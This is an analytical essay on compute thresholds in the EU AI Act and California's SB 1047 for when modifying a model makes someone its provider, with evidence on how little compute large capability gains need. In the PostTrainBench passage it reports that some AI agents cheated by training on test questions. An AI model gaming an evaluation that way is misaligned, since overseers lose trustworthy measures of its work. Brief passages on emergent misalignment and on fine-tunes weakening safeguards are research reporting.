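T also needs regular revision. Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025), in *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models*, propose fixed review periods and continuing assessment by regulators and expert groups. For base models already above T, only tests of the modified model can distinguish a harmless modification from a dangerous one, because the sum of compute exceeds T in both cases.

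M > T is the natural rule for identifying well-resourced companies, because the modifier's own compute M roughly reflects what it spent. Identifying such companies was one of the stated purposes of SB 1047. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection defended the bill as affecting only models that cost more than $100 million in computing power, and the California Legislature wrote in its findings that startups and academic researchers should keep their access to AI innovation and compute.

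The money a company needs to reach a fixed FLOP threshold rises and falls with the price of compute. Mowshowitz expected 3 × 10^25 FLOP to cost less than $10 million by January 2027. At October 2026 rents it costs about $46 million on H100s, though newer chips may do the same work for less. Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Ticks Higher Overnight* cites figures from the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz in which H100 rents were up 35% since January, H200 rents were up 160%, and even the six-year-old A100 cost more than at the start of the year.

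SB 1047's fine-tuning rule applied only if the base model was above 10^26 FLOP, a test of the model's scale, and the modifier used at least 3 × 10^25 FLOP, mostly a test of spending. If a company added 5 × 10^25 FLOP, worth about $76 million, to a model trained with 9 × 10^25, the total would be 1.4 × 10^26, but the rule would not apply because the base model was below the threshold. To cover the modified model, the state would have had to argue that the whole 1.4 × 10^26 counted as training a single new model.

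The European Commission uses the same fraction for the duty to document a modification and the duty to assess systemic risk. The fraction suits documentation, which depends on how much the model changed. It is much less suitable for assessing systemic risk, which depends on what the model can do, and a test of combined compute like the one in the April draft would be better for that duty.

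## Whether modification compute predicts capability gained

A compute trigger identifies changed models only if modifications that use more compute change models more. It misses a modification that makes a model much more capable while staying below the threshold, and it raises a false alarm when a modification exceeds the threshold but barely changes the model. Published experiments include many misses. False alarms are harder to find, partly because few developers have used a third of a base model's compute on a modification and published test results from before and after it.

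### Gains converted into training compute

Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, reviewed methods for improving a model after its first training. Each method had its own tests, and five more points on a maths test can't be compared with five more on a general-knowledge test. So they converted every improvement into a "compute-equivalent gain":

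1. Measure the score of a model trained with compute C.
2. Apply the method and measure the new score.
3. Estimate C′, the compute needed to train a model that reaches the new score without the method.
4. The gain is C′ / C.

Toolformer is a language model with 6.7 billion parameters, which its developers fine-tuned to use a calculator, a search engine and a few other tools. It then beat GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters, on tests of factual knowledge, maths and questions about dates. Davidson and colleagues estimate that GPT-3 took 20 times as much training compute, so the fine-tuning helped more on these tests than a 20-fold increase in training compute would have. The fine-tuning took about 0.1% of the original training compute.

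| Method | Training cost as a share of B | Compute-equivalent gain |
|---|---|---|
| A checker trained on step-by-step feedback | about 0.001% | about 8, on maths |
| Fine-tuning to use a web browser | about 0.01% | more than 13, on answering questions |
| Fine-tuning to follow instructions (InstructGPT) | about 0.31% | more than 3,900 on following instructions, none on many language tests |
| Choosing among many sampled programs (AlphaCode) | about 0.45% | about 6, on coding |
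| Fine-tuning a small model on a larger one's explanations | about 2.5% | about 10, on a range of tests |
| Fine-tuning on carefully cleaned science and maths text | about 10% | about 5 on science and engineering, more than 67 on maths |

Increasing ordinary pretraining compute by a third gives a compute-equivalent gain of at most 4/3, by definition. Every method in the table exceeded that gain on its own test. All of them used less than a third of B, and less than the quarter of B that California briefly adopted as its threshold.

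Modifications that take more training compute also don't always bring larger gains. AlphaCode's selection method used 450 times as large a fraction of B as the step-by-step checker and brought a slightly smaller gain, though on a different test. Davidson and colleagues observed that larger gains tend to require more compute for either fine-tuning or use, and a rule based on M counts only the compute for fine-tuning. Prompting a model to reason step by step needs no training. It brought a gain of more than 9 on many tests, but using the model then took about ten times as much compute.

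Davidson and colleagues ran no experiments and estimated these figures from other people's published results, so they have little confidence in any single one. The gains are also mostly narrow. A model with a gain of 20 on maths isn't as good at everything as one trained with 20 times the compute. But the modifications use so much less compute than the threshold that better estimates of the gains would not change the conclusion that the threshold misses them.

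### The s1 model in full

A later experiment allows a more exact calculation. In *s1*, Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025) looked for the simplest way to make an ordinary model reason at length before answering. They started from Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, an open-weight model from Alibaba. They collected 59,029 questions, mostly in mathematics, and had one of Google's Gemini models write out its reasoning and answer for each. They removed questions that a Qwen model could already solve, then picked 1,000 from 50 subject areas, favouring those with long reasoning. Fine-tuning on these took 26 minutes on 16 H100 chips.

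At the H100's peak of about 10^15 operations per second:

M ≈ 16 × (26 × 60) × 10^15 ≈ 2.5 × 10^19 FLOP

The *Qwen2.5 Technical Report* (2024) puts the pretraining data at 18 trillion tokens. If the 32-billion-parameter model read all of it once:

B ≈ 6 × (32 × 10^9) × (18 × 10^12) ≈ 3.5 × 10^24 FLOP

M / B ≈ 0.000007, or 0.0007%

M overstates the compute used for the modification, because chips don't run at their peak. A third of B, the original model's training compute, is about 46,000 times M, and California's threshold of 3 × 10^25 FLOP is over a million times M. The run would cost about $19 at $2.74 an hour.

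Muennighoff and colleagues tested the model on the 30 questions of the 2024 AIME, a competition for strong high-school mathematicians, and on two larger question sets. They also tried a technique at the time of use, called budget forcing. When the model is about to stop reasoning, the software instead adds the word "Wait", so the model continues and often corrects itself.

| Test | Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | After training | After training, with forced longer reasoning |
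|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 26.7% | 50.0% | 56.7% |
| MATH500 (competition maths) | 84.0% | 92.6% | 93.0% |
| GPQA Diamond (doctoral-level science) | 49.0% | 56.6% | 59.6% |

On AIME, the model went from 8 correct answers to 15 after training, and to 17 with forcing. Training therefore accounts for seven of the nine extra answers. The other two came from forcing, which a compute trigger would not count.

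This split probably attributes too much to training. The model learned from the examples to reason at length, so some of the seven also come from compute spent on each answer. To test whether heavier use alone would have been enough, Muennighoff and colleagues asked the untrained model each question 64 times and took the most common answer. It still did worse than the trained model, so training added something that repetition couldn't.

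The measured gain also depends on how the tester runs the original model. *Budget Internalization* (2026) reports an experiment on Qwen3.5-4B, a small model that often kept reasoning until its token allowance ran out. Forcing it to answer within 4,000 tokens, with no training, raised its accuracy by 56 percentage points on GPQA and 9 on AIME. A company that tested such a model before and after fine-tuning, without forcing an answer, could credit the fine-tuning with a large gain that came mostly from the model answering before its tokens ran out.

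The s1 experiments also come close to a direct test of whether compute predicts gain, because Muennighoff and colleagues repeated the training on other data:

- 1,000 questions picked at random from the same pool gave 36.7% on AIME.
- 1,000 questions spread evenly across subjects, with no regard to difficulty, gave 26.7%, the same as the untrained model.
- All 59,000 questions gave 53.3%, against 50.0% for the chosen 1,000.

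The first two runs used roughly as much compute as s1 and gained much less. The last run used 394 chip-hours, about 56 times s1's 7. Their AIME scores differed by one question, which is well within chance. The last run was no better than s1 on MATH500 and about half a point better on GPQA. Even this run used only about 0.04% of B.

More data can still help. DeepSeek, the Chinese developer of the open-weight model R1, fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B on 800,000 examples written by its own models, and the fine-tuned model scored 72.6% on AIME. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports two or three passes over the data and a maximum of 32,768 tokens per example. Training therefore used at most 79 billion tokens, or 0.44% of the 18 trillion used to pretrain the base model. In both projects, a stronger model wrote the examples, so part of what the smaller model learned came from compute that M does not count.

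### DeepSeek-R1 and the growth of reinforcement learning

R1 is the clearest public case of a large gain from reinforcement learning with a published cost. DeepSeek started from its own base model, DeepSeek-V3, and rewarded it for correct answers that a program could check. *DeepSeek-R1* reports a total of 147,000 hours on Nvidia's H800 chip, or $294,000 at $2 an hour. A first experimental version took 101,000 of those hours, R1 took 41,000, and creating examples for fine-tuning took 5,000. DeepSeek's report on V3, as quoted in *DeepResearchEval* (2026), gives 2.788 million H800 hours for that model's full training.

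M/B is 5.3% in chip-hours but probably lower in FLOP, because reinforcement learning spends much of its time generating attempts, which uses the chips less efficiently. Epoch AI assumes that chips run at 15% to 35% of peak speed during pretraining and 5% to 20% during reinforcement learning. Those ranges put M/B between 0.8% and 7%, with a middle value of about 2.6%. Even at the chips' peak speed, the whole project could not have used more than about 5 × 10^23 FLOP, which is a sixtieth of California's fixed threshold.

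Compared with the released version of V3, which had its own post-training, R1's scores rose by very different amounts:

| Test | DeepSeek-V3 | DeepSeek-R1 |
|---|---|---|
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 36.2 | 65.9 |
| GPQA Diamond | 59.1 | 71.5 |
| SimpleQA (short factual questions) | 24.9 | 30.1 |
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 88.5 | 90.8 |
| IF-Eval (following exact instructions) | 86.1 | 83.3 |

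A regulator worried about hacking would look at the near-doubling in programming, while one who checked general knowledge would see almost nothing.

Within a single run, more training did improve ability. As DeepSeek trained the first version of its model, accuracy on the hardest grade of maths problems rose from about 55% to 90%. Compute is therefore some guide to progress when the method, data and model stay the same, but these differ between modifiers.

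R1's ratio of reinforcement learning compute to V3's compute is small by current standards. To reach the relative threshold of one third, its reinforcement learning would have needed 6 times as many chip-hours, or about 13 times as many if the chips ran at half the efficiency of pretraining. At $2 per chip-hour, that would have cost between $1.9 million and $3.7 million, which a well-funded startup could pay. Reaching the fixed threshold of 3 × 10^25 FLOP at the same low efficiency would take about 67 million chip-hours, or $135 million. So as reinforcement learning grows, modifiers of mid-sized models will cross the relative threshold long before the fixed one.

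Cursor's own training for Composer 2.5 used more than five times B, the compute used to train the base model, Kimi K2.5. Whether Cursor's training exceeded 3 × 10^25 FLOP depends on the size of B. By the 6ND formula, Kimi K2.5 would need to have been trained on at least 27 trillion tokens for Cursor's training to exceed that threshold, 50% more than Qwen2.5 was trained on.

Cursor's results don't show how much capability this compute added. Composer 2 scored 61.7 on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a test of work at the command line, and 73.7 on SWE-bench Multilingual, a test of software repairs. eWeek reports that Cursor compared those scores with its previous model's 47.9 and 65.9, but a comparison with the base model, Kimi K2.5, would have been more informative. Rush, in *A technical report on Composer 2*, reports that lowering the model's prediction error through further pretraining made the later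 reinforcement learning work better. If that holds generally, doing both improves a model more than the separate gains from each would suggest, and counting the compute for only one would understate the change.

According to the industry analysts SemiAnalysis, OpenAI built o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series on the same base model, GPT-4o, and for 18 months drew its gains from post-training alone. In DeepSeek's comparison on LiveCodeBench, GPT-4o scored 32.9 and o1 scored 63.4, which is consistent with a large effect from post-training. But nobody outside OpenAI can check which base model it used, and SemiAnalysis gives no figure for M.

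Part of the gain from reinforcement learning also appears only when the model uses more compute to answer. Epoch AI points out that a model trained this way solves harder tasks largely by taking more steps.

### New ability or better access to old ability

Muennighoff and colleagues explain s1's result by supposing that the model had already seen a great deal of reasoning in pretraining, so the 1,000 examples only activated what it had learned. Several reinforcement learning experiments support a similar explanation, which would account for why so little compute can produce a large gain in capability.

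Yue and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, compared models before and after reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. The trained model did better when each model got one attempt per problem, but the base model overtook it when each got many attempts and a single correct one was enough. For example, a base model that solves a problem 5% of the time has a 96% chance of solving it at least once in 64 attempts. Training can raise the 5% to 60%, which looks like a new skill if the models are tested with only one attempt.

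Yue and colleagues found that the range of problems a model could solve at all often shrank as reinforcement learning went on, and that the base model already sometimes produced the lines of reasoning the trained models used. The six algorithms they tested gave similar results. Distillation, by contrast, could give a model new patterns of reasoning.

*Rethinking RL for LLM Reasoning* (Akgül, Kannan and colleagues, 2026) compared a base model with its reinforcement-trained version token by token. The researchers had the base model write an answer and recorded which token the trained model ranked highest at each position. The two models' choices differed at only 1% to 4% of positions, and the trained model's choice was almost always among the base model's top five. When the researchers substituted the trained model's choices at those positions, the base model exactly matched the trained model's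 accuracy.

That last result is weaker than it sounds because the models always picked their most likely token, so correcting every disagreement must reproduce the trained model's answer. The experiment does show how rare the disagreements are. Random substitutions at the same positions didn't help.

The more useful finding for a compute trigger is that a method from Akgül and colleagues matched or beat full reinforcement learning on six maths tests with about a thousandth of the compute. The method trains only at the points where the base model is most uncertain, and it needs a few dozen problems and some minutes on one chip. With that saving, a modification that used a third of B would use about 0.03% of B. The researchers worked with maths and with models of up to 32 billion parameters, so nobody knows whether the saving would hold for something like Composer. Whether reinforcement learning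 can take reasoning beyond the base model is also still disputed, and *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) argues that it can.

How much a higher success rate matters for safety depends on whether users can check the answers. Someone who wants a program that breaks into a computer can run 64 attempts and see which one works, so a base model with a 5% success rate already poses most of the danger. When advice is hard to check, as with a laboratory procedure, raising the success rate from 5% to 60% makes the model much more useful.

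Whether a modification draws out an existing ability or adds a new one also affects who should be responsible. If a modification that uses little compute only draws out what a model could already do, the original developer could have looked for that ability before release, and it is reasonable to hold them responsible for doing so. If the modification adds an ability, it was not there for the original developer to find. Davidson and colleagues suggest starting protective measures below the level of capability considered dangerous, as a "safety buffer" that leaves room for improvements other people make later.

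Before releasing its open-weight model gpt-oss in August 2025, OpenAI tried to measure how much more capable fine-tuning could make it. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes fine-tuning the model to be as capable as possible in biology and hacking. The fine-tuned model was still less capable than OpenAI's o3, a closed model that the company rated below its "High" risk level in both fields. It may have added slightly to the biology capabilities already available from other open-weight models, without advancing the frontier much. The study contributed to OpenAI's decision to release gpt-oss.

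This is the best evidence against the fear that a determined modifier can always make a model dangerous. But it comes from the company that wanted to release the model, and it covers only one model at one time. A worst case found in August 2025 also remains the worst case only if later modifiers are no more skilled.

### What ten hours on one chip can do

Modifiers are getting better, and some are now AI agents. *PostTrainBench* (Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) gave agents such as Claude Code a base model, a test to raise its score on, and ten hours with one H100. The agents had to find data on the web, write the training code and submit a trained model. The benchmark used four base models of 1.7 to 4 billion parameters and seven tests, from school arithmetic to health advice.

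Ten hours at peak speed is 3.6 × 10^19 FLOP, and renting the chip cost up to about $30. For the smallest base model, this much compute would reach a third of B, the compute used to train the base model, only if the developer had trained it on fewer than 11 billion tokens. Modern developers use trillions, and with 10 trillion tokens, M/B would be 0.035%.

In one run, Claude Opus 4.5 tried to improve Gemma-3-4B at writing short Python programs. Its first attempt, on 203,178 examples, ran out of time about two-fifths of the way through training. It then cut the data to 20,000 examples, fixed a problem with a missing file and trained again on 30,000. Gemma's score rose from zero, measured on a first sample of 20 problems, to 37.3%.

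The best agent raised the average score across all the tests from 7.5% to 23.2%. The versions that the original developers post-trained, usually with thousands of chip-hours, averaged 51.1%. The agents could do better than the developers on narrow targets. One agent brought Gemma-3-4B to 89% on a test of calling software functions correctly, compared with 67% for Google's own version.

Most of the 16-point average gain was achievable without training. The base models often failed because they didn't follow the expected format, and one scored 8.5% on a multiple-choice test where guessing would give 25%. With a few worked examples in the prompt, the base models averaged 18.1%. Some agents also cheated, for instance by training on the test questions. Rank and colleagues used a language model to detect this and replaced the affected scores with the base model's score.

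Later results have weakened the first objection. *TrainExplorer* (2026) tested newer agents under the same limits, including the same compute allowance. OpenAI's Codex running GPT-5.6 Sol averaged 36.2%, and a multi-agent system that first lists training strategies from published research averaged 39.0%. On school arithmetic, the multi-agent system reached 78.5%, against 45.0% for the prompted base models.

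The allowance also didn't determine the result. In the first round, agents with the same ten hours had average scores ranging from 7.2%, slightly worse than the untouched models, to 23.2%. *What is Missing from AI Post-Training AI* (2026), an analysis of 1,338 runs, found that current agents carry out their chosen plan reliably and improve on the base model on every test. The remaining differences come mostly from which plan they choose.

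*Singularity-Bench* (2026) found something similar for larger stages of training when it compared agents with human-built systems on the same hardware. On a task from the stage between pretraining and post-training, Claude Opus 5.5 scored 0.319 and the human-built system scored 0.175. On post-training, the best agents only matched the human-built system.

These models are small, and most of the tests measure skills that raise little concern. But fine-tuning can also improve more concerning skills. *Training LLM Agents to Automate LLM Post-Training with RSI-Dojo* (2026) fine-tuned a 35-billion-parameter open model on records of agents fine-tuning other models. Its score on a shorter version of PostTrainBench rose from 5.8 to 53.3, about level with GPT-5.5.

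*Athanor* (2026) describes agents that carry out post-training from start to finish for about $12,000, including the cost of running the agents. Spent entirely on H100s at $2.74 an hour, that would buy about 8 × 10^21 FLOP at half their peak speed. This reaches a third of B only if B is below 2.4 × 10^22 FLOP, and the European Commission generally doesn't treat a model that small as general-purpose. A project on this budget could therefore hardly ever make anyone a provider under the compute criterion.

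### Expensive training that changes little

The threshold would clearly give a false alarm if a company used more than a third of B to modify a finished model and the model's general ability stayed roughly the same. This might happen if the company trained the model further on a language it handles badly and the model's other skills did not change. Companies have little reason to publish these results, so such cases are probably more common than published work suggests.

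Alibaba's Qwen models give an idea of the compute involved in continued pretraining, although Alibaba modified its own models and so wouldn't count as a downstream modifier:

- It made Qwen2.5-Math by training Qwen2.5 on more than 1 trillion further tokens of mathematical text, according to *A Comparative Study of Specialized LLMs as Dense Retrievers* (2025). That is about 6% of the original 18 trillion.
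- Qwen2.5-Coder's training data came to more than 5.5 trillion tokens. If a modifier trained a finished Qwen2.5 model on that much code, M/B would be at least 31%, so close to the line that a 30% error in the estimate could decide the matter.
- Alibaba built Qwen2-57B-A14B by enlarging its 7-billion-parameter Qwen2 model and training the result on 4.5 trillion more tokens. By the 6ND formula, with 14 billion active parameters, M is about 130% of B.

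So continued pretraining reaches the relative threshold much more easily than the fine-tunes and agents above, whatever it does for capability.

The *Qwen2 Technical Report* (2024) contains the closest thing to a documented false alarm. Alibaba expanded a pretraining set from 7 trillion tokens to 12 trillion by accepting lower-quality text, and the model trained on the larger set did not perform significantly better. The two models were trained separately, so neither was a modification of a finished model. But a company that took a model trained on the 7 trillion tokens and trained it on the additional 5 trillion would have an M/B of 71%. It would become a provider even though the improvement would probably be negligible. A rule that assumed each doubling of compute brings the same gain would predict more than two-thirds of that gain.

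Reinforcement learning can also use much more compute than it needs. If a method that uses a thousandth of the compute gives the same maths scores, most of the compute in the full version produced no gain that a regulator could measure. Some training improves one ability but weakens another. *Budget Internalization* found that training a model to answer within 4,000 tokens improved its short answers but removed its ability to benefit from longer reasoning, and making it think longer afterwards didn't restore that ability.

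Applying a compute threshold to a modification that adds no capability isn't always a mistake. A public summary of five trillion new training tokens would be useful even if the model got no better, but an assessment of systemic risk would be wasted effort.

### Changes in behaviour

A modification can also change what a model tends to do without making it more capable. For example, a small fine-tune can weaken the safeguards that a developer trained into a model.

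Modifying a model can also cause harm that the modifier didn't intend. In emergent misalignment, fine-tuning on a narrow task makes a model misbehave across a broad range of questions. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) studied why it affects some questions more than others. They tested whether a different training schedule could let a model learn the narrow task equally well and behave better elsewhere, and found no strong example.

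Researchers found that a model's internal activity as it read the test questions before fine-tuning could help predict how well it would behave on each question afterwards. This is a first step towards forecasting the damage from fine-tuning, which the European Commission's advisers doubted anyone would manage soon. The prediction requires access to the model's internals and a set of test questions, so it can't be made from the amount of compute alone.

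No compute threshold in use or under discussion would identify cases of emergent misalignment from narrow fine-tuning, because such fine-tuning uses so little compute. A review of likely consequences also tends to miss them, because they are unexpected.

### Misses and false alarms under each design

The table compares the modifications that have enough published data against the two kinds of threshold. All the FLOP figures are upper limits because they assume chips running at peak speed or the maximum number of tokens.

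| Modification | M/B | M as a share of 3 × 10^25 FLOP | Measured change |
|---|---|---|---|
| s1 | 0.0007% | under 0.0001% | AIME from 27% to 50% |
| One PostTrainBench run | about 0.04%, assuming 10 trillion base tokens | about 0.0001% | average from 8% to 39% with the best system |
| DeepSeek's fine-tune of Qwen2.5-32B | under 0.44% | under 0.1% | AIME from 27% to 73% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.8% to 7% | under 2% | LiveCodeBench from 36 to 66 |

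Both thresholds miss all four, so a higher-of or lower-of rule would miss them too.

Lowering the fraction to 1% of B would probably catch R1, along with the two most expensive methods in Davidson and colleagues' review. But for a base model trained with 10^23 FLOP, 1% costs about $1,500 at October 2026 prices, so the rule would also cover many student projects. To catch s1, the fraction would have to be so low that 12 minutes on one H100 would exceed it for the same base model.

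The sum B + M > T is the only design that can cover a modification as small as s1, and only when the base model is already above T or just below it. For such a model, it would cover both the 1,000-example run that doubled the AIME score and the one that left it unchanged, because the sum doesn't measure the quality of the examples. For s1 itself, the sum is about 3.5 × 10^24 FLOP, below both California's threshold of 10^26 and Europe's of 10^25.

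False alarms come almost entirely from the relative threshold, because real modifications of ordinary size can reach only that one. Training Qwen2's largest model, with 72 billion parameters, on five trillion tokens of poor text would use about 2 × 10^24 FLOP, which is 71% of B but only 7% of California's fixed threshold. A fixed threshold would produce false alarms only for much larger base models.

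A small M is almost useless for judging how much a model has improved. A large M is a better sign that something has changed, since companies rarely spend millions of dollars on training they expect to do nothing. However, the evidence for this comes from very few cases with tests before and after modification. Cursor could add a useful case by publishing Kimi K2.5's scores beside Composer's on the same tests, including some unrelated to code.

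## Whether the compute can be known and added up

A modifier can take M from its own records, but a threshold defined as a fraction also requires B, which the original developer may keep secret.

EU law gives the modifier little help in finding out the original model's compute. The developer has to record this figure, but the European Commission lists it only in the documentation that the AI Office can request. Companies that build on the model get separate documentation, and the Commission's list for that includes the model's architecture, parameters and training data, but not its compute. Developers of open-source models may be exempt from both kinds of documentation, unless the model poses systemic risk. The Commission can demand the figure from the developer later, but the modifier needs it before then to tell whether it has any duties.

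### The fallback when B is unknown

The European Commission planned for this. If a modifier can't be expected to know B and can't estimate it, the threshold becomes a third of a legal threshold instead of a third of B:

- For a systemic-risk base model, it is a third of 10^25, or 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP.
- For any other general-purpose base model, it is a third of 10^23, or 3.3 × 10^22 FLOP.

These are the fixed cutoffs of the April 2025 draft, kept as a backup, with the second now ten times higher.

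For a base model trained with 5 × 10^26 FLOP, the threshold is 1.7 × 10^26 FLOP if the modifier knows that figure and 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, 50 times lower, if it doesn't. At October 2026 rental prices for H100 chips, training to the higher threshold would cost about $250 million and training to the lower one about $5 million.

| Base model's compute (B) | Class | Threshold if B is known | Threshold if B is unknown | Known threshold divided by unknown |
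|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 × 10^23 | General-purpose | 10^23 | 3.3 × 10^22 | 3 |
| 9 × 10^24 | General-purpose | 3 × 10^24 | 3.3 × 10^22 | 90 |
| 1.1 × 10^25 | Systemic-risk | 3.7 × 10^24 | 3.3 × 10^24 | 1.1 |
| 5 × 10^26 | Systemic-risk | 1.7 × 10^26 | 3.3 × 10^24 | 50 |

The jump is largest for models just below the systemic-risk threshold. Someone who doesn't know B gets a threshold 100 times lower for the 9 × 10^24 model than for the slightly larger one in the next row. The modifier also has to find out which class the base model belongs to, which depends mostly on B.

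A low fallback makes sense because modifiers would have a reason not to ask for B if not knowing it raised their threshold. The fallback is nearly always the lowest threshold that a model of that class could have, so a modifier gains by finding out B. The exception is a model that the Commission designates as having systemic risk although its compute is below 10^25. If B for such a model were 4 × 10^24, the fallback would be two and a half times the threshold of a third of B.

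But if the original developer keeps B secret, the burden falls on the modifier. A company that adds 10^25 FLOP to the 5 × 10^26 FLOP model has increased its compute by 2%, but if it can't find out B, it takes on the full set of systemic-risk duties. A developer that doesn't want rivals to build on its model could make it harder for them by keeping B secret.

The Commission also doesn't define how rough an estimate can be and still count. Suppose a modifier knows that its base model has 32 billion active parameters and guesses that the developer used between 10 and 40 trillion training tokens. The 6ND formula then gives a B between 1.9 × 10^24 and 7.7 × 10^24, so the threshold is at least 6.4 × 10^23. If the AI Office didn't accept this fourfold range as an estimate, the threshold would fall to 3.3 × 10^22, at least 19 times lower. The modifier should therefore write down its guess and the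 reasons for it.

### California's duty to share the number

SB 1047's short-lived 25% version had a more direct answer: the original developer had to give fine-tuners enough information to work out the percentage.

The duty fell on the only party that had the figure and would have taken almost no staff time. But anyone can download an open-weight model, so its developer can inform every modifier only by publishing B, which would let competitors work out roughly what the training cost, a figure developers keep confidential. A rounded figure would be enough for most modifiers, since few of them use anywhere near a quarter or a third of B. A state can also impose the duty only on developers within its reach, and many base models that people modify come from abroad.

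Europe could adopt the same duty by adding one line to the documentation that developers already prepare for downstream companies. To reach open-source developers, the duty would also have to cover models exempt from that documentation.

### What counts as training compute

Even a developer that wants to share its training compute has to decide what to include. The European Commission uses two definitions. For a model without systemic risk, it counts the compute "directly contributing to parameter updates". For a model with systemic risk, or to check whether a model has it, the Commission counts cumulative compute, which includes nearly all the compute used to improve the model.

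| Compute used for | Included in the cumulative total? |
|---|---|
| Updating the model's weights | Yes |
| Generating private synthetic data, including samples the developer threw away | Yes |
| Generating synthetic data that is publicly accessible | No |
| Training existing weights that the model starts from | Yes |
| Failed experiments whose results the developer discarded | No |
| Tests and red-teaming (deliberate attacks on the model to find weaknesses) | No |
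| Training a separate model that scores answers during reinforcement learning | No |
| Training the parent model in distillation | No |

Some discarded work counts toward the compute total and some doesn't. If a developer generates 100 samples and keeps the best 10, the compute for all 100 counts, because it couldn't have picked the 10 without the rest. If an experiment in generating data fails and the developer discards all the results, none of its compute counts, because only the staff learned anything from it. A developer that keeps even one sample in a thousand from a poor experiment therefore has to count the whole experiment.

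The Commission excludes the compute used to generate publicly available synthetic data because it may be impossible to tell such data from other public data. A modifier close to a threshold could therefore lower its total by publishing its synthetic data. This effect is probably unintended, though it might be good.

The Commission doesn't mention rollouts, the attempts that a model generates during reinforcement learning. The compute used to generate them should count under the cumulative definition, since they are private data made to train the model. Whether it counts under the narrower definition is unclear, because generating a rollout changes no parameters, but the update that follows depends on the rollout.

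Whether unused attempts count can decide whether a modifier becomes a provider. Suppose a modifier starts with Qwen2.5-32B, which was pretrained on 18 trillion tokens, and its reinforcement learning trains on 2 trillion tokens, using one attempt in ten. If only the updates count, at 6N per token, the modification's compute is 11% of the base model's. If every attempt counts, at 26N per trained token, it is 48%. By the 6ND formula, this base model is below 10^25, so the narrower definition applies, and the modifier can't tell from the guidelines whether it is a provider.

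California's SB 1047 also had to define "fine-tuning". When the 25% clause appeared, Mowshowitz wanted the bill to specify that the term included extra pretraining-style training. The later text, as quoted in JD Supra's *Proposed California AI Law SB 1047*, defines fine-tuning as adjusting a trained model's weights "by exposing it to additional data". That plainly covers continued pretraining such as Cursor's. Whether it covers reinforcement learning depends on whether a model's own attempts count as "additional data", which a lawyer could argue either way.

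### Errors that change the result

The two estimation methods, 6ND and chip-hours, agree well on ordinary pretraining. In its April draft, the European Commission applied both to a language model with 1.1 billion parameters and got 1.98 × 10^22 and 2.1 × 10^22 FLOP, a difference of about 6%. The estimates can differ much more for other kinds of training or when a company has to guess one of the inputs.

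Compute estimates depend partly on the assumed chip utilisation. Between April and July 2025, the Commission lowered the utilisation it assumed for the image model in its annex from 56% to 50%, which reduced its compute estimate from 1.2 × 10^23 to about 1.1 × 10^23. At 46% utilisation, the same chip-hours would put the model below the 10^23 threshold.

Chip-hours can also include work that the Commission leaves out. To save memory, developers often discard intermediate results and recompute them later in the same training step. Recomputing all of them adds a forward pass, about 2N operations, to the usual 6N, so a company that doesn't subtract it can overstate M by up to a third. If the company takes B from the 6ND formula, a true ratio of 26% can come out as 35%, and it would wrongly conclude that it is a provider.

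The most dangerous mistake is to count all the parameters of a model that uses only some of them on each token. The Commission's April formula used the number of active parameters. The final version uses the total and applies only to dense models, so a model like Kimi K2.5 has no official formula. A modifier that put all 1.04 trillion of Kimi K2.5's parameters into the formula would overstate B by a factor of 32. If it then measured M in chip-hours, it would put Composer 2.5's ratio at 17%, well below the threshold, when the ratio is about 5.7.

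A ratio also combines two errors. If M and B can each be off by the 30% that the European Commission allows, the true ratio lies between

0.7 / 1.3 ≈ 0.54 and 1.3 / 0.7 ≈ 1.86

times the estimated one. An estimated ratio of exactly one third could mean anything from 18% to 62%. With a fixed cutoff, only M's error matters, and a company that puts itself exactly at the threshold is really somewhere between 70% and 130% of it.

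A careful modifier can usually do better than this worst case. If it uses the 6ND formula for both amounts, any error in N cancels, leaving only the error in the token counts. The modifier knows its own token count almost exactly, and B's is reliable if the original developer published it. So a relative threshold is less certain than a fixed one when the two estimates come from different methods, but it can be about as certain when they come from the same method.

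The AI Office is likely to settle close cases in private. It has relied mainly on technical discussions with companies and expects to use its formal powers when those fail, according to CADE's *European Commission clarifies obligations for general-purpose AI models under AI Act*. The lawyer Andreas Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the AI Office sent model providers its first formal requests on 24 August 2026. Such requests could establish B for a base model whose developer has not disclosed it.

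### Distilled and merged models

A ratio test applies only when someone has changed an original model's weights, so it doesn't apply when a company distils a large model into a smaller one that starts from random weights. The company may still be the provider of a new model, but only if the smaller model counts as general-purpose.

Suppose the new model has 3 billion parameters and is trained on 2 trillion tokens written by a much larger parent model. This training takes 3.6 × 10^22 FLOP, about a third of the indicative threshold of 10^23 for general-purpose models. If the parent has 200 billion active parameters, writing the tokens takes about 8 × 10^23 FLOP, over 20 times as much as the training. The European Commission's narrower definition appears to exclude this generation because it doesn't directly update the new model's parameters. Even the cumulative definition excludes the parent's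 training. The new model therefore falls below the threshold, although it may have acquired much of the parent's ability. The Commission could still make an exception and treat it as general-purpose if it performs well on a wide range of tasks.

A fixed cutoff does no better, since 3.6 × 10^22 is about a thousandth of SB 1047's threshold of 3 × 10^25. Of the rules governments have written, BIS's export control came closest to catching distillation, because it could add the parent model's training compute to the new model's.

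The count depends heavily on the starting weights. If the company initialised its small model with part of the parent's weights, the parent's training compute would count toward the small model's cumulative total. If the parent was trained with 10^26 FLOP, that total would be at least ten times the systemic-risk threshold. With random starting weights, the total is about 8 × 10^23 FLOP, even if the two finished models behave alike.

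Developers can merge two models with the same architecture by averaging their weights. The Commission adds up the compute used to train the weights being merged, so merging two models trained with 6 × 10^24 FLOP each gives 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP, which is above the systemic-risk threshold. But the merging itself takes almost no compute, so whoever does it doesn't become a provider through the one-third criterion.

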